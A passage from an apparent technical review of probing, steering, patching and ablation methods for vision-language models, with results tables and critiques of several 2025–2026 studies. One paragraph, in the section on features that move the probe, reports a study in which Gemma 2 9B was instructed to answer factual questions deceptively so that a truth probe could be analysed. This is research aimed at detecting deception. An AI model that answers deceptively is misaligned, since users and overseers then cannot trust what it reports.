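Here v is usually a difference in means, and α sets the strength. If adding v makes the model call a green light red, its answer is sensitive to that direction at that layer.

Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs the model on a picture of a red light and stores its hidden states. During a second run, on a picture of a green light, the researcher replaces the hidden states at a chosen layer and set of positions with the stored ones, then lets the remaining layers run. If the answer switches to "red", the copied states carried information that affects the answer.

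Almost any large change to a hidden state can alter an answer, so each intervention needs a comparison:

| Intervention | Comparison | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating a direction | Ablating random directions that remove equally large parts of the hidden states | Any removal of that size would do the same damage |
| Steering | Adding a random vector of the same length | The answers are unstable at that strength |
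| Erasing chosen positions | Erasing as many random positions, as in the diagram study | Losing that much of the picture does the damage |
| Patching | A mismatched donor, meaning hidden states from an unrelated input | Any intact set of hidden states would have the same effect |

### Steering toward cats, cartoons and justice

In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) steered six models toward four kinds of visual concept. For each concept, they took 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and averaged the differences between their last-token hidden states. They added this vector at one layer at a time, with α = 1, and measured how often the model then named the concept. The table gives the success rate at each model's best layer. Evenness is 1 if steering works equally well at every layer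 and close to 0 if it works at only a few.

| Kind of concept | Example | Average success (%) | Range over models (%) | Average evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | cat | 58.7 | 39.5–64.7 | 0.071 |
| Visual style | cartoon | 25.7 | 11.8–56.2 | 0.338 |
| Emotion | happiness | 75.4 | 55.6–90.0 | 0.341 |
| Abstract concept | justice | 25.3 | 16.0–36.0 | 0.429 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that models encode entities in a few layers and spread abstract concepts over many. But the profile across layers could also be even if steering did very little and the model sometimes used the word anyway. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 has the most even profile for abstract concepts (0.732), and its best success rate is only 27.6%. Success rates for steering with a random vector of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations.

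The vectors also come from the last token, just before the model answers, so a "cat" vector may partly encode the word the model is about to produce. Steering with it shows that the model can be pushed into saying "cat", but not that the model relies on the same direction when there is a cat in the picture.

In another experiment, the vector came from geometry diagrams with and without auxiliary lines, which people draw to help solve a problem. Adding it raised the model's scores for words like "parallel" but not for words like "connect". Accuracy on geometry problems hardly changed, and Gemma 3 27B, the best of the three models tested, gained 1.6 points. Deng and colleagues interpret this as a disconnect between perception and reasoning. But the vector is an average over many diagrams, so it can't indicate which line to draw in a particular problem, and there was little reason to expect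 it to help.

### A puzzle that models can read but not solve

Dai, Wang and Xie combined probes with patching in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026). They showed models a grid of cards, each giving an item's cost, weight, value, color, type and list of compatible items. The model had to choose three items (or two, if there were only two cards) that stayed within cost and weight budgets, included a required color, did not exceed a limit on one type, and were all compatible with one another. Each puzzle had exactly one valid choice. They used 400 puzzles for each grid size (two, four, six and eight cards).

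The models could read the cards but failed most of the puzzles. Qwen2.5-VL-3B made no mistakes on 8,000 cards shown one at a time. When it saw a full grid of eight cards and answered questions about one card at a time, it got every attribute of every card right in 362 of 400 puzzles. It solved 5.75% of the eight-card puzzles, and 5.80% of the 362 in which it had read every card correctly. Picking three of the eight cards at random would solve 1.8%, since there are 56 possible choices. Gemma 3 27B, the best of the eight models, solved 19.75% from the picture and 33.5% when it received the same facts as text.

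When the prompt described the three target cards, Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified all three in 97.5% of the eight-card cases, compared with 12.25% when the prompt stated the rules and the model had to solve the puzzle. Locating the cards was therefore not the main difficulty. When the researchers tested the rules separately, the model satisfied the color and type rules in 95.25% of cases, the budgets in 49.5% and the compatibility rule in 29.75%. These figures are hard to compare because some rules allow more sets of cards than others. Guessing would satisfy them about 65%, 27% and 6% of the time, so the model beat guessing by the largest factor on compatibility, where its score was lowest.

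Dai and colleagues trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt to see what the model had encoded before it answered. A membership probe predicted whether a given card belonged to the solution, and a correctness probe predicted whether the model would solve the puzzle. They chose layers by nested cross-validation and tested the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL and the 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3. With eight cards in the picture, membership probes reached an average AUROC of 0.685 to 0.729, depending on the model, and correctness probes reached 0.521 to 0.611. With four cards, the membership probes scored at least 0.96 for every card.

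In the eight-card results, a probe might reach 0.7 by judging each card alone, because a cheap, light card that is compatible with many others is more likely to be in the solution. The results therefore may not mean that the models had worked out much of the solution and then failed to use it. A baseline trained on each card's own attributes would show how much of the score this explains. Scores also differed between cards. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they were 0.83 to 0.87 for card A and 0.61 to 0.74 for the others, possibly because the hidden state just before the answer reflects the first item the model is about to name.

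The correctness probes had few successes to learn from, because Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved only 23 of the 400 eight-card puzzles. With that few successes, the AUROC of a probe that had learned nothing would have a standard deviation of about 0.06. The probes' low scores may therefore reflect a shortage of examples rather than a lack of information in the hidden states.

### Repairing wrong answers

For the patching experiment, Dai and colleagues altered one card outside the solution to make it tempting. They gave it a low cost and weight, a high value and the required color, but left it incompatible with the other items, so the valid choice stayed the same. They used only the pairs in which the model solved the original puzzle and failed the altered one. Then they ran the altered puzzle again and replaced the whole prompt's hidden states at one layer with those from the original puzzle. The mismatched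 donor was another puzzle, with a different solution, that the model had not seen in altered form.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B has 36 layers, or blocks, numbered from 0. These are its results for 99 pairs with four cards, not the eight used in the probe comparison above:

| Block | Repaired with matching states (%) | Repaired with mismatched states (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.96 | 0 |
| 24 | 87.88 | 0 |
| 27 | 3.03 | 2.02 |

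The result at block 0 mainly confirms that the method works. Replacing the whole prompt that early is almost the same as showing the model the original puzzle, which it was already known to solve. The zero for mismatched states is also almost guaranteed, because a model that solves the donor's puzzle gives an answer that is wrong for the current puzzle.

The sharp drop between blocks 24 and 27 is more informative. It probably marks where the answer tokens stop drawing on the prompt, not where the model makes its mistake. The researchers replaced hidden states only in the prompt, and the model names its items several tokens into its answer. Those answer tokens can draw on the prompt at each layer. If they already contain the necessary information before block 27, replacing the prompt's states there is too late to change the answer. Dai and colleagues also caution that the range of layers where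 repair works need not be where the error began.

They also replaced the image positions and the text positions separately. At block 0, the share of failures repaired was 96 percentage points higher with matching image states than with mismatched ones, while matching text states gave no advantage. By block 24, the advantage was 37 points for image states, 36 for text states and 88 for both together. Information from the picture had evidently spread to the text tokens, so replacing only one group left traces of the misleading card in the other.

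The way the researchers selected the pairs limits what the repair rates can show. Of 1,000 four-card pairs, 145 qualified. In another 78, the model failed the original and solved the altered version, so some of the 145 failures probably came from unstable answers rather than from the tempting card. With eight cards, only 118 of 4,800 pairs qualified, and the model failed both versions in 4,534. The experiment cannot show whether those failures could be repaired, because they had no correct run to copy from. Other models had even fewer qualifying pairs, with 34 to 60 at four cards and 6 to 13 at eight.

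The patching also does not test whether the model uses what the membership probes found, because it replaced entire hidden states, including everything about the altered card. A direct test would change only the membership directions and check whether the model's choice of items changed accordingly.

### When decoding and causal effect come apart

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes could decode and what a model used. They studied a vision transformer, an image model without a language decoder, which they trained to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes. In one experiment, they copied the hidden state for object A from a picture of objects A and B into a picture of A alone. In the middle layers, this changed the model's count from one to two, even though A was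 in both pictures. Object A's hidden state must therefore have carried some information about the rest of the first picture, although linear probes recovered the count from such states only weakly.

In the final layers, probes on the object tokens were over 90% accurate, but patching those tokens had no effect. Probes on the CLS token, an extra token that the model uses to produce its answer, were also about 90% accurate in the middle layers, but patching it changed the count only in the final layers.

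The weak probe result in the middle layers is compatible with the patching effect, because the probe had to identify the exact count out of ten, while the patch only had to push the model from one to two. When the donor had three objects and the recipient had one, patching the shared object raised the count to two but never to three, which suggests that the object's hidden state held a rough count. The object tokens could not have affected the answer at the last layer, just like the visual tokens at the last decoder layer in the diagram study. The researchers confirmed the general pattern on 20 pairs of pictures, but they used only one small model.

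Chameleon-7B gives a more extreme contrast. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish written problems about whether a set of directions leads back to the start from problems about whether a logical expression is true or false. The probes scored 100% at all 32 layers. They then ablated the direction that separates the model's text tokens from its image tokens. At layer 5, this lowered accuracy on the directions problems by 27.6 points and raised it on the logic problems by 5.6. Accuracy on the directions problems fell by about 21 points when the ablation was at layer 6 or 7, and by at most 6 points at layers 0 to 4. Ablating the same direction at layer 20 had no harmful effect.

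A difference in vocabulary easily explains the perfect probe scores. One task uses words such as "left" and "forward" and the other uses "and" and "or", so a probe can distinguish them at any depth. The probe also concerned which task the model was doing, whereas the ablation concerned the contrast between text and images. The case is therefore a good warning against using a probe's accuracy to choose a layer, but weaker evidence that the model ignores spatial information it has encoded.

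The model's score on these yes-or-no problems fell from about 42% before the ablation to 14% after it. A model that lost all knowledge of the route should still score near 50%, so the ablation must also have changed how the model answered, and the size of the drop doesn't measure lost knowledge alone.

Zhang and colleagues used random directions to check that the damage was specific to the text-image direction. Ablating the text-image direction over layers 0 to 7 lowered scores on the directions problems by 15.2 points more than on the logic problems. For twenty random directions that removed equally large parts of the hidden states, the average difference was −1.9 points. In another test, they ablated the text-image direction at layer 5 and added it back at layer 6, which recovered 8.0 of the 13.2 points lost in that run. Random directions recovered 6.8 points on average, so the recovery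 is weak evidence that this particular direction matters.

In Qwen3-VL 8B, the direction with the strong causal effect was a poor probe. It distinguished the two tasks with 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%.

### Features that move the probe but not the answer

A probe may also combine features that the model uses with others that it does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a truth probe into features. The probe was trained on Gemma 2 9B, a text-only model, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked the autoencoder's features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

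Ablating features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Ablating an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. But the probe's score shifted by 24% when the researchers removed the probe-only features and by 5% when they removed the shared ones. The model still gave a valid "True" or "False" every time, so the ablation had not simply broken it.

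Part of the difference arises because the shared features were chosen for their effect on the answer. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The probe-only features still had several times the effect of random ones, so they are relevant to the model.

### Why removing one direction is a weak test

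If ablating a probe's direction leaves the answers unchanged, it is tempting to conclude that the model does not need the information. But the information may still be there. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a simple example. Let a hidden state contain the same label y twice:

h = (y, y)

If a hidden state is (y, y), a probe can read y perfectly from the first component. Ablating that probe's direction gives (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can still read y perfectly from the second component. If the model also reads the second component, its answers do not change, even though they depend entirely on y. Its answers collapse if it reads the first component instead. The ablation does not test whether the model can work without y in either case, because y is still available in the hidden state.

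Jiang studied 60 small sequence models trained to track a running state, such as whether the number of 1s so far is even (parity) or how deeply a bracket is nested. After removing the probe's direction from each model's hidden states, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered states. In 58 models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

In a stronger test, the researcher fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another probe to what is left, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. Removing all of those directions at once tests whether the model can work without any of the information a linear probe can find at that layer. As a control, the researcher removes the same number of random directions.

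On parity and a task about rearranging three objects, a test that removed one direction missed almost all of the models' dependence on the information. It reduced their accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the full set of directions eliminated 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model type, while removing random sets eliminated at most 3.9%.

The stronger test also has limits. When Jiang removed 100 of 128 dimensions to erase bracket depth, a linear probe still did better than chance. Removing 100 random dimensions reduced the models' accuracy above chance by 31% to 64%, so the comparison was clearer with only 32 removed. In larger pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before Jiang stopped at 256 directions. Information encoded nonlinearly could also remain, as in the earlier example of two traffic lights whose colors match or differ.

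With only two labels, ablating the difference in means instead of the probe's direction takes less compute. In Jiang's example this difference is (1, 1), and removing it leaves nothing of y. In general, this ablation makes the two groups' means identical, and logistic regression can then do no better on that data than predict how common each label is. Refitting the probe on new examples is still worthwhile, because their means will differ slightly.

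Patching can reveal a dependence that ablation misses. At one late layer of a pretrained model on the parity task, removing any single direction made no difference, but copying in the hidden state from another input moved the output scores 97.5% of the way to that input's scores.

### Effects the model would not show by itself

An intervention can also produce a convincing change through a route that the model does not normally use. Jiang recounts how Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024. Suppose h₁ is 1 for a red light and −1 for a green one, but no later layer uses it. Suppose also that h₂ is always 0 in ordinary runs, but setting it to 1 would make the model answer "red". In ordinary runs, the model's decision about color depends on something other than h₁ or h₂.

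A researcher now patches only the direction (1, 1)/√2, which separates red from green perfectly because of h₁. A red light has the hidden state (1, 0) and a green light has (−1, 0). Giving the green light the red light's value along this direction means adding (1, 1), which produces (0, 1). The later layers read the 1 in h₂ and answer "red". The patch changes the answer as the researcher predicted, even though the model never uses this direction to identify a color. Comparing the patch with one along a random direction would not expose the problem, because the random direction would probably have a weaker effect. The researcher could expose it by checking whether hidden states like (0, 1) ever occur in ordinary runs.

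Steering can take hidden states outside their usual range in the same way. Deng and colleagues found that when they raised α to 5, steering in the middle layers still made models name the concept, but the success rate fell sharply in the last layers. When they subtracted concept vectors instead of adding them, the models mentioned the object less often, as expected, but the internal score for its name rose enormously.

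Deng and colleagues suggest that cross-attention layers kept supplying visual evidence and the model overcompensated, but the models they tested have no such layers for images. Ordinary attention to the visual tokens could have had a similar effect, though the unusual hidden states might equally have caused the surge.

Even an improvement in accuracy can be ambiguous. Juanico and Atienza point out in *FLIP* that a change in behavior may reflect better use of the picture, unstable output or damage. They altered the last hidden state of vision-language models by setting a minimum value for each of its components, and varied the strength of the change. Weak changes did nothing, moderate ones improved object detection and reduced counting errors, and strong ones suppressed too much. Before treating the moderate changes as more than a generic disturbance, they also required that the gains accompany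 better use of the image, that they depend on coherent features, and that the same pattern not appear on a control task about left and right.

### What a positive or a null result supports

Suppose that ablating a "red" direction stops a model from calling red lights red, while ablating random directions that remove as much from the hidden states does not. The researcher can conclude that the model's answers to these questions depend on that direction at that layer. But the direction may also carry information other than color, and the model may work out the color elsewhere. A successful steering or patching experiment is evidence that the change is enough to alter the answer. To claim that the model normally answers this way, the researcher also needs evidence that the altered hidden states resemble ordinary ones.

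A null result is harder to interpret because an intervention can fail in many ways. The model may have been guessing from the start, another position may hold a copy of the information, or the change may have been too small. Even if none of 100 answers changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as 3%. A null result is more convincing if a refitted probe falls to chance accuracy and the same kind of intervention changes answers in a case where the model is known to depend on the hidden states.

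One of Jiang's parity models comes close to this standard. With 23 directions removed, a new probe was 51.4% accurate (guessing gives 50%), and the model performed as well as before. The model evidently did not need anything that a linear probe could find at that layer, although it may have used the same information in a nonlinear form.

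## Do multimodal models hold answers that they fail to give?

A probe often recovers the right answer from a model's hidden states in cases where the model itself answers wrongly. Researchers measure this as the probe-response gap, which is the accuracy of the best layer's probe minus the accuracy of the model's answers:

gap = max over ℓ of A_probe(ℓ) − A_answer

Suppose the best probe identifies the color of a traffic light in 90% of pictures and the model names it correctly in 65%. Some or all of this 25-point gap may arise because the probe was trained on the task, is scored at its best layer and doesn't have to put its answer into words. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the model held answers that it failed to give.

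### Dog breeds, counting and position

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes at three points in several vision-language models: the outputs of the vision encoder, the projector and the language decoder. At each point, they averaged the vectors for a picture into one. They also had the models choose an answer from a list. LLaVA-1.5 7B gave these accuracies, in percent:

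| Task | Chance | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Decoder-output probe | Text answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 6.6 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds | 6.6 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Counting, one to four | 25 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Left, right, above or below | 25 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder recognizes breeds well but the decoder fails to use this information. They suggest that the decoder lacks training, since only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concern dog breeds. A larger decoder helped, but LLaVA-NeXT 34B still named only 49.4% of the breeds, while a probe on its encoder identified 91.0%.

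The probe was trained on labeled pictures of every breed, whereas the model was given no examples. Results for CLIP, an image-and-text model, suggest how much this can matter. CLIP answers by comparing a picture's vector with vectors for sentences such as "There are three cats". A probe trained on its picture vectors counted correctly 93.5% of the time, while CLIP's own matching was correct 49.0% of the time. This gap of 44.5 points is more than three times LLaVA-1.5's gap in counting, although CLIP has no language decoder in which the information could get lost.

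The position of the second probe might explain the fall from 88.7% to 25.9% on dog breeds. Unequal training cannot, because both figures come from trained probes. The second probe reads the tokens of the model's response. If the model has just written the wrong breed, the hidden states of those tokens probably encode mostly that word. This would also explain why the probe and the answers have the same accuracy in counting. The right breed could still be decodable at the visual tokens or at the end of the prompt. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Yuhui Zhang and colleagues in which probes on the last decoder layer classified images about as well as probes on the vision encoder. Probing all these positions in one model, with the same breeds, would show whether the decoder loses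 the information or the response tokens don't contain it.

On the spatial task, LLaVA-1.5 answered more accurately than the encoder probe, and the gap was larger for the 13B version, which scored 74.0% against the probe's 50.5%. This was not true of LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which scored 37.6%, or the two BLIP models, which scored 25.0% and 26.8%. Chandhok and colleagues blame the encoders for losing information about position. However, Vicuna, a text-only language model, scored 25.6% on the same questions, so LLaVA-1.5 must have got the extra information through its encoder.

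The encoder probe probably failed for the simpler reason that it receives only the picture. A picture of a dog to the left of a cat also shows a cat to the right of a dog. Unless the picture somehow reveals which object the question is about, the probe can at best tell a horizontal arrangement from a vertical one and guess the direction, which gives 50%. The encoder probes for all the models scored between 47.0% and 50.5%. Averaging over patches also discards much of the information about where things are. A fairer test would give the probe the name of the object in question and separate averages for different parts of the picture.

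### Questions about documents

Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, measured the gap for four kinds of yes-or-no question about documents and simple graphics:

| Task | Example | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual attributes | Is the background black? | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Word recognition | Is the text in the image "Spencerlan"? | 100,000 | 10,000 |
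| Page structure | Is the red boxed region a title? | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Charts | Is Pale Green the minimum? | 74,913 | 6,111 |

The study covered Qwen2.5-VL 32B, Gemma 3 27B and LLaVA-NeXT 13B. At every decoder layer, it trained separate linear probes on the average of the image tokens, the average of the question's tokens, the average of all tokens, and the last token. The best probe was more accurate than the model's answers for every model and task. The last token usually gave the highest accuracy, often at a layer before the final one.

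Probes on the image tokens mostly stayed near 50%. This was almost inevitable because the image came before the question, and the same image feature, such as a black background, can make "yes" the right answer to one question and "no" to another.

Picking the best layer after seeing the results raises the probe's score only slightly here, because the test sets are large. If none of the Qwen model's 64 layers contained anything relevant, the best layer's expected score on 10,000 questions would be about 51.2%, by the formula used earlier for the diagram study. This selection effect could not produce a 25-point gap.

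The choice of test questions is a more serious problem. Kawasaki and colleagues kept only examples that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, had got wrong, which discarded 78% of the candidates. This filter lowers the answer accuracy of any model that makes similar mistakes, and it may also raise the probe's accuracy. Where the small model answered the same yes-or-no question, the right answer is always the opposite of its answer. A probe trained on such questions could learn to detect which answer a Qwen model tends to give and reverse it, even if the hidden states don't encode the right one. Gemma and LLaVA-NeXT showed the gap too, which is some evidence against this explanation, although different models often make the same mistakes. Repeating the test on unfiltered questions would show how much the filter contributes to the gap.

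The answer format may also have lowered the models' accuracy. The prompt told them to reply with 1 for yes and 0 for no, which adds a step that the probe doesn't need. A model might also favor one digit. If it nearly always replies 0, it will score close to 50% even if its score for 1 is reliably higher when the right answer is yes than when it is no. Researchers could test for this by fitting a single cut-off to the difference between the two scores on a few hundred training questions. Any part of the gap between the probe and the model's answers that disappears was due to bias toward one digit.

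### What fine-tuning does to the gap

Fine-tuning addresses the objection about unequal training more directly, because the model then practices the same task as the probe. Kawasaki and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 32B on each task, updating either all decoder layers or only some of them. They called layers 13 to 43 the middle layers. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the probes read the last token:

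| Task | Answers before | Probe before | Gap before | Answers, all layers tuned | Gap, all layers tuned | Answers, middle layers tuned | Gap, middle layers tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual attributes | 68.0 | 92.8 | 24.8 | 92.3 | 4.3 | 93.2 | 3.2 |
| Word recognition | 54.4 | 79.8 | 25.4 | 68.1 | 16.3 | 70.0 | 14.4 |
| Page structure | 66.5 | 92.9 | 26.4 | 83.4 | 9.5 | 82.9 | 10.3 |
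| Charts | 63.3 | 70.5 | 7.1 | 66.5 | 5.6 | 66.4 | 5.7 |

On three tasks, much of the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's closed. On page structure, the model's answers improved by 17 points while the probe's accuracy hardly changed, so the model had apparently learned to use information it already encoded. The diagram study found the same for the direction of arrows.

Kawasaki and colleagues write that tuning intermediate layers consistently worked better than tuning all layers. Tuning only the middle layers beat full tuning on just two of the four tasks. Some combination of lower and middle layers beat full tuning on every task, but the best combination varied. For page structure and charts, tuning the lower layers first and then the middle ones worked best, raising answer scores to 88.3% and 70.3%, respectively.

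They also take the remaining gap as evidence that a lack of fine-tuning cannot fully explain the problem. But they may not have fine-tuned the models enough. When they tuned only the upper layers and the final output layer, accuracy on visual attributes rose only from 68.0% to 68.6%. The output layer is a linear readout of the last token, so with enough training it should do about as well as a linear probe in the same place. The probes and the fine-tuned models received a similar number of updates (roughly 400 and 500), but the probes' initial learning rate was a thousand times higher. Fine-tuning until the answers stop improving would show whether any gap remains.

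### Perceptual and cognitive failure

Theodoridis and colleagues wanted to know why small models make mistakes about traffic. They used the driving simulator CARLA to create sets of images that were identical except for one detail, such as which of a truck's blinkers was on. They placed the objects 5 to 50 meters away. They tested six models with fewer than four billion parameters, including two training variants of one model. They trained the probes on scenes from some simulated towns and tested them on scenes from another.

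To compare the probe with the model's answers, they probed the last token at the last layer, so the probe's score could not be inflated by choosing the best layer. Only a linear step remains between this hidden state and the output scores, so a linear probe is a natural test of what can still affect the answer. The table shows the accuracy of the answers, then that of the probe, in percent, at the shortest distance. Chance is 20% for the number of barrels and 50% for the other questions.

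| Question | InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-2B | Ovis2.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian? | 87.0 / 94.8 | 94.0 / 95.7 | 99.0 / 99.5 |
| How many traffic barrels? | 74.2 / 96.1 | 88.0 / 97.6 | 86.8 / 98.4 |
| Which blinker is on? | 50.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 53.0 / 63.0 | 45.0 / 60.5 | 50.0 / 64.9 |
| Which way is the bicycle moving? | 50.0 / 79.0 | 40.0 / 75.0 | 49.0 / 84.0 |

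Theodoridis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In a perceptual failure, the last layer does not linearly encode the relevant detail, so both the probe and the model do badly. The pedestrian's direction comes close to being a perceptual failure. In a cognitive failure, the probe succeeds but the model still answers wrongly, as InternVL3.5 did with the blinker. The distinction is useful because a better vision encoder might help with perceptual failures, while cognitive failures may call for different training of the decoder.

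The boundary is not sharp, though, and a probe accuracy of 79% for the bicycle could count as either kind of failure. A perceptual failure can also begin after the encoder. At short range, probes that kept the left and right parts of the image separate recovered the bicycle's direction well from the encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, so some of the loss must have occurred later. At 20 meters or more, these probes were close to chance.

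The study also shows that a poor answer format can easily make a model seem unable to answer a question that it can answer. The answers above come from a prompt that listed the possible answers and required a single word. When the researchers asked only the question and compared the scores of the possible answers, Ovis2.5's accuracy on the blinker fell from 100% to 50%. Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell by as much when it was asked which side of the road a pedestrian was on. A researcher who tried only the second format would have reported a 50-point gap on questions that the models could answer perfectly.

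*Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) examines a related problem. If the prompt asks the model to reason before it answers, the next token begins an explanation, so the answer labels' scores at that point do not measure which answer the model would eventually give.

InternVL3.5 scored 50% on the blinker in both formats, which makes it a better candidate for a real failure. To find out why, Theodoridis and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' output scores and limited it to a few of the roughly 150,000 tokens. In many other cases, the classifier closed most of the gap by using words similar in meaning to the answers, such as "none" for "no". These words may have been taking probability away from the expected answer. For InternVL3.5 and the blinker, the classifier barely helped, and the tokens it chose were unrelated to left or right.

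The researchers then used the probes' directions to steer the models' descriptions. InternVL3.5 switched to the other blinker in 26 of the 31 images where it had originally named the correct one. This suggests that the direction can affect what the model writes. But the researchers counted an image as a success if any of five steering strengths worked, and they did not try random vectors for comparison.

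The images are simulated, but probes trained on them also worked on real photographs for two of the concepts. Depending on the model, they correctly identified whether a pedestrian was present in 81.5% to 97.6% of photographs and counted pedestrians correctly in 61.5% to 90.4%. Blinkers and directions, where the largest gaps occurred, were not tested on real photographs.

### Details without names

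A model may also fail to use a visual detail because it has no word for it. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of images. The first image has one marked point, and the model must choose which of four points in the second image corresponds to it. Some points have familiar names, such as a bicycle's pedal, while others do not, such as the junction between two tubes of its frame. The paper includes similar tests with named and unnamed shapes (stars and circles versus random squiggles) and with the faces of celebrities and invented people.

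Their readout needs no labeled training examples. It compares the hidden states at the marked point with those at the four options and picks the most similar. These are the results for Qwen3-VL 8B, in percent, where the gap is the readout's accuracy minus that of the better kind of answer:

| Material | Direct answer | Answer after written reasoning | Readout at best layer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
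| Points with names | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 3.3 |
| Points without names | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 | 13.7 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 | 29.0 |
| Celebrity faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 | 7.6 |
| Invented faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

The gap was larger for things without names in nearly every model and test, though the difference was sometimes small for faces. Qwen3-VL 8B was much worse at matching squiggles when it reasoned in writing. Shahgir and colleagues attribute such drops to inaccurate verbal descriptions, which lead the model to wrong answers.

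The readout was not trained on the task, so the model had no disadvantage in training here. But the researchers gave the readout the location of each point and made the comparison themselves, whereas the model had to find the marks, compare the points and choose a letter. A successful readout therefore shows only that the hidden states contain the details needed to work out the answer. A probe that predicts the correct option from the hidden state at the last token would test more directly whether the model has worked it out.

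To test the role of names, the researchers taught Qwen3-VL 2B to name individual squiggles. Its accuracy at matching them rose from 29.0% to 86.0% with names of ordinary objects, 70.2% with human names and 62.8% with random strings. Gemma 3 4B also improved with all three kinds of name, but did best with random strings, at 65.1%. Learning the names required practice at telling the squiggles apart, which might have helped even without the names. A fair control would give the model equally demanding practice on the same squiggles without names.

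Qwen3-VL 2B could learn to match shapes without names. After fine-tuning on 1,000 matching problems with squiggles, it matched new squiggles of similar complexity with 98.7% accuracy. Its accuracy on small mazes, which it had never seen in training, also rose from 34.2% to 99.4%. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that relying on names is a habit from training and that the architecture can support direct visual comparison.

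### Scoring the same answers twice

The probe-response gap compares two different tasks, since the probe chooses a label and the model has to produce words. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a stricter measure for text models, in which both sides score the same candidate answers. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may also use its hidden states. For each question, they pair every correct candidate with every incorrect one and compute

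K = share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score

A model has hidden knowledge, in their sense, if an internal score gives a higher average K than any external score, by more than chance would explain.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
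|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The model's probability of generating "Volvo" is higher than for three of the incorrect answers, and its probability of generating "Volvo Buses" is higher than for none of them, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. It would have failed as an ordinary classifier with a cut-off of 0.5, because it gives both correct answers a probability below 0.5.

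Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They trained a linear probe on separate questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and chose its layer using a third set of questions. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct.

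This design addresses several objections to the simpler gap. The researchers did not use the test questions to choose the layer, and the probe could not learn the tested facts from its training data. They also tried three external scores and used the best one. The probe still had an advantage because it was trained on about 2,000 labeled examples, while the external scores used none. Fine-tuning the model on the same examples to judge whether an answer is true would make the comparison more even.

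The probe reads a hidden state that the model computes after it has been given "Volvo Buses" as a candidate answer. A high score shows that the model can recognize the answer as correct, but it does not show that the answer was in its hidden states beforehand. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, because the samples often did not include the correct answer.

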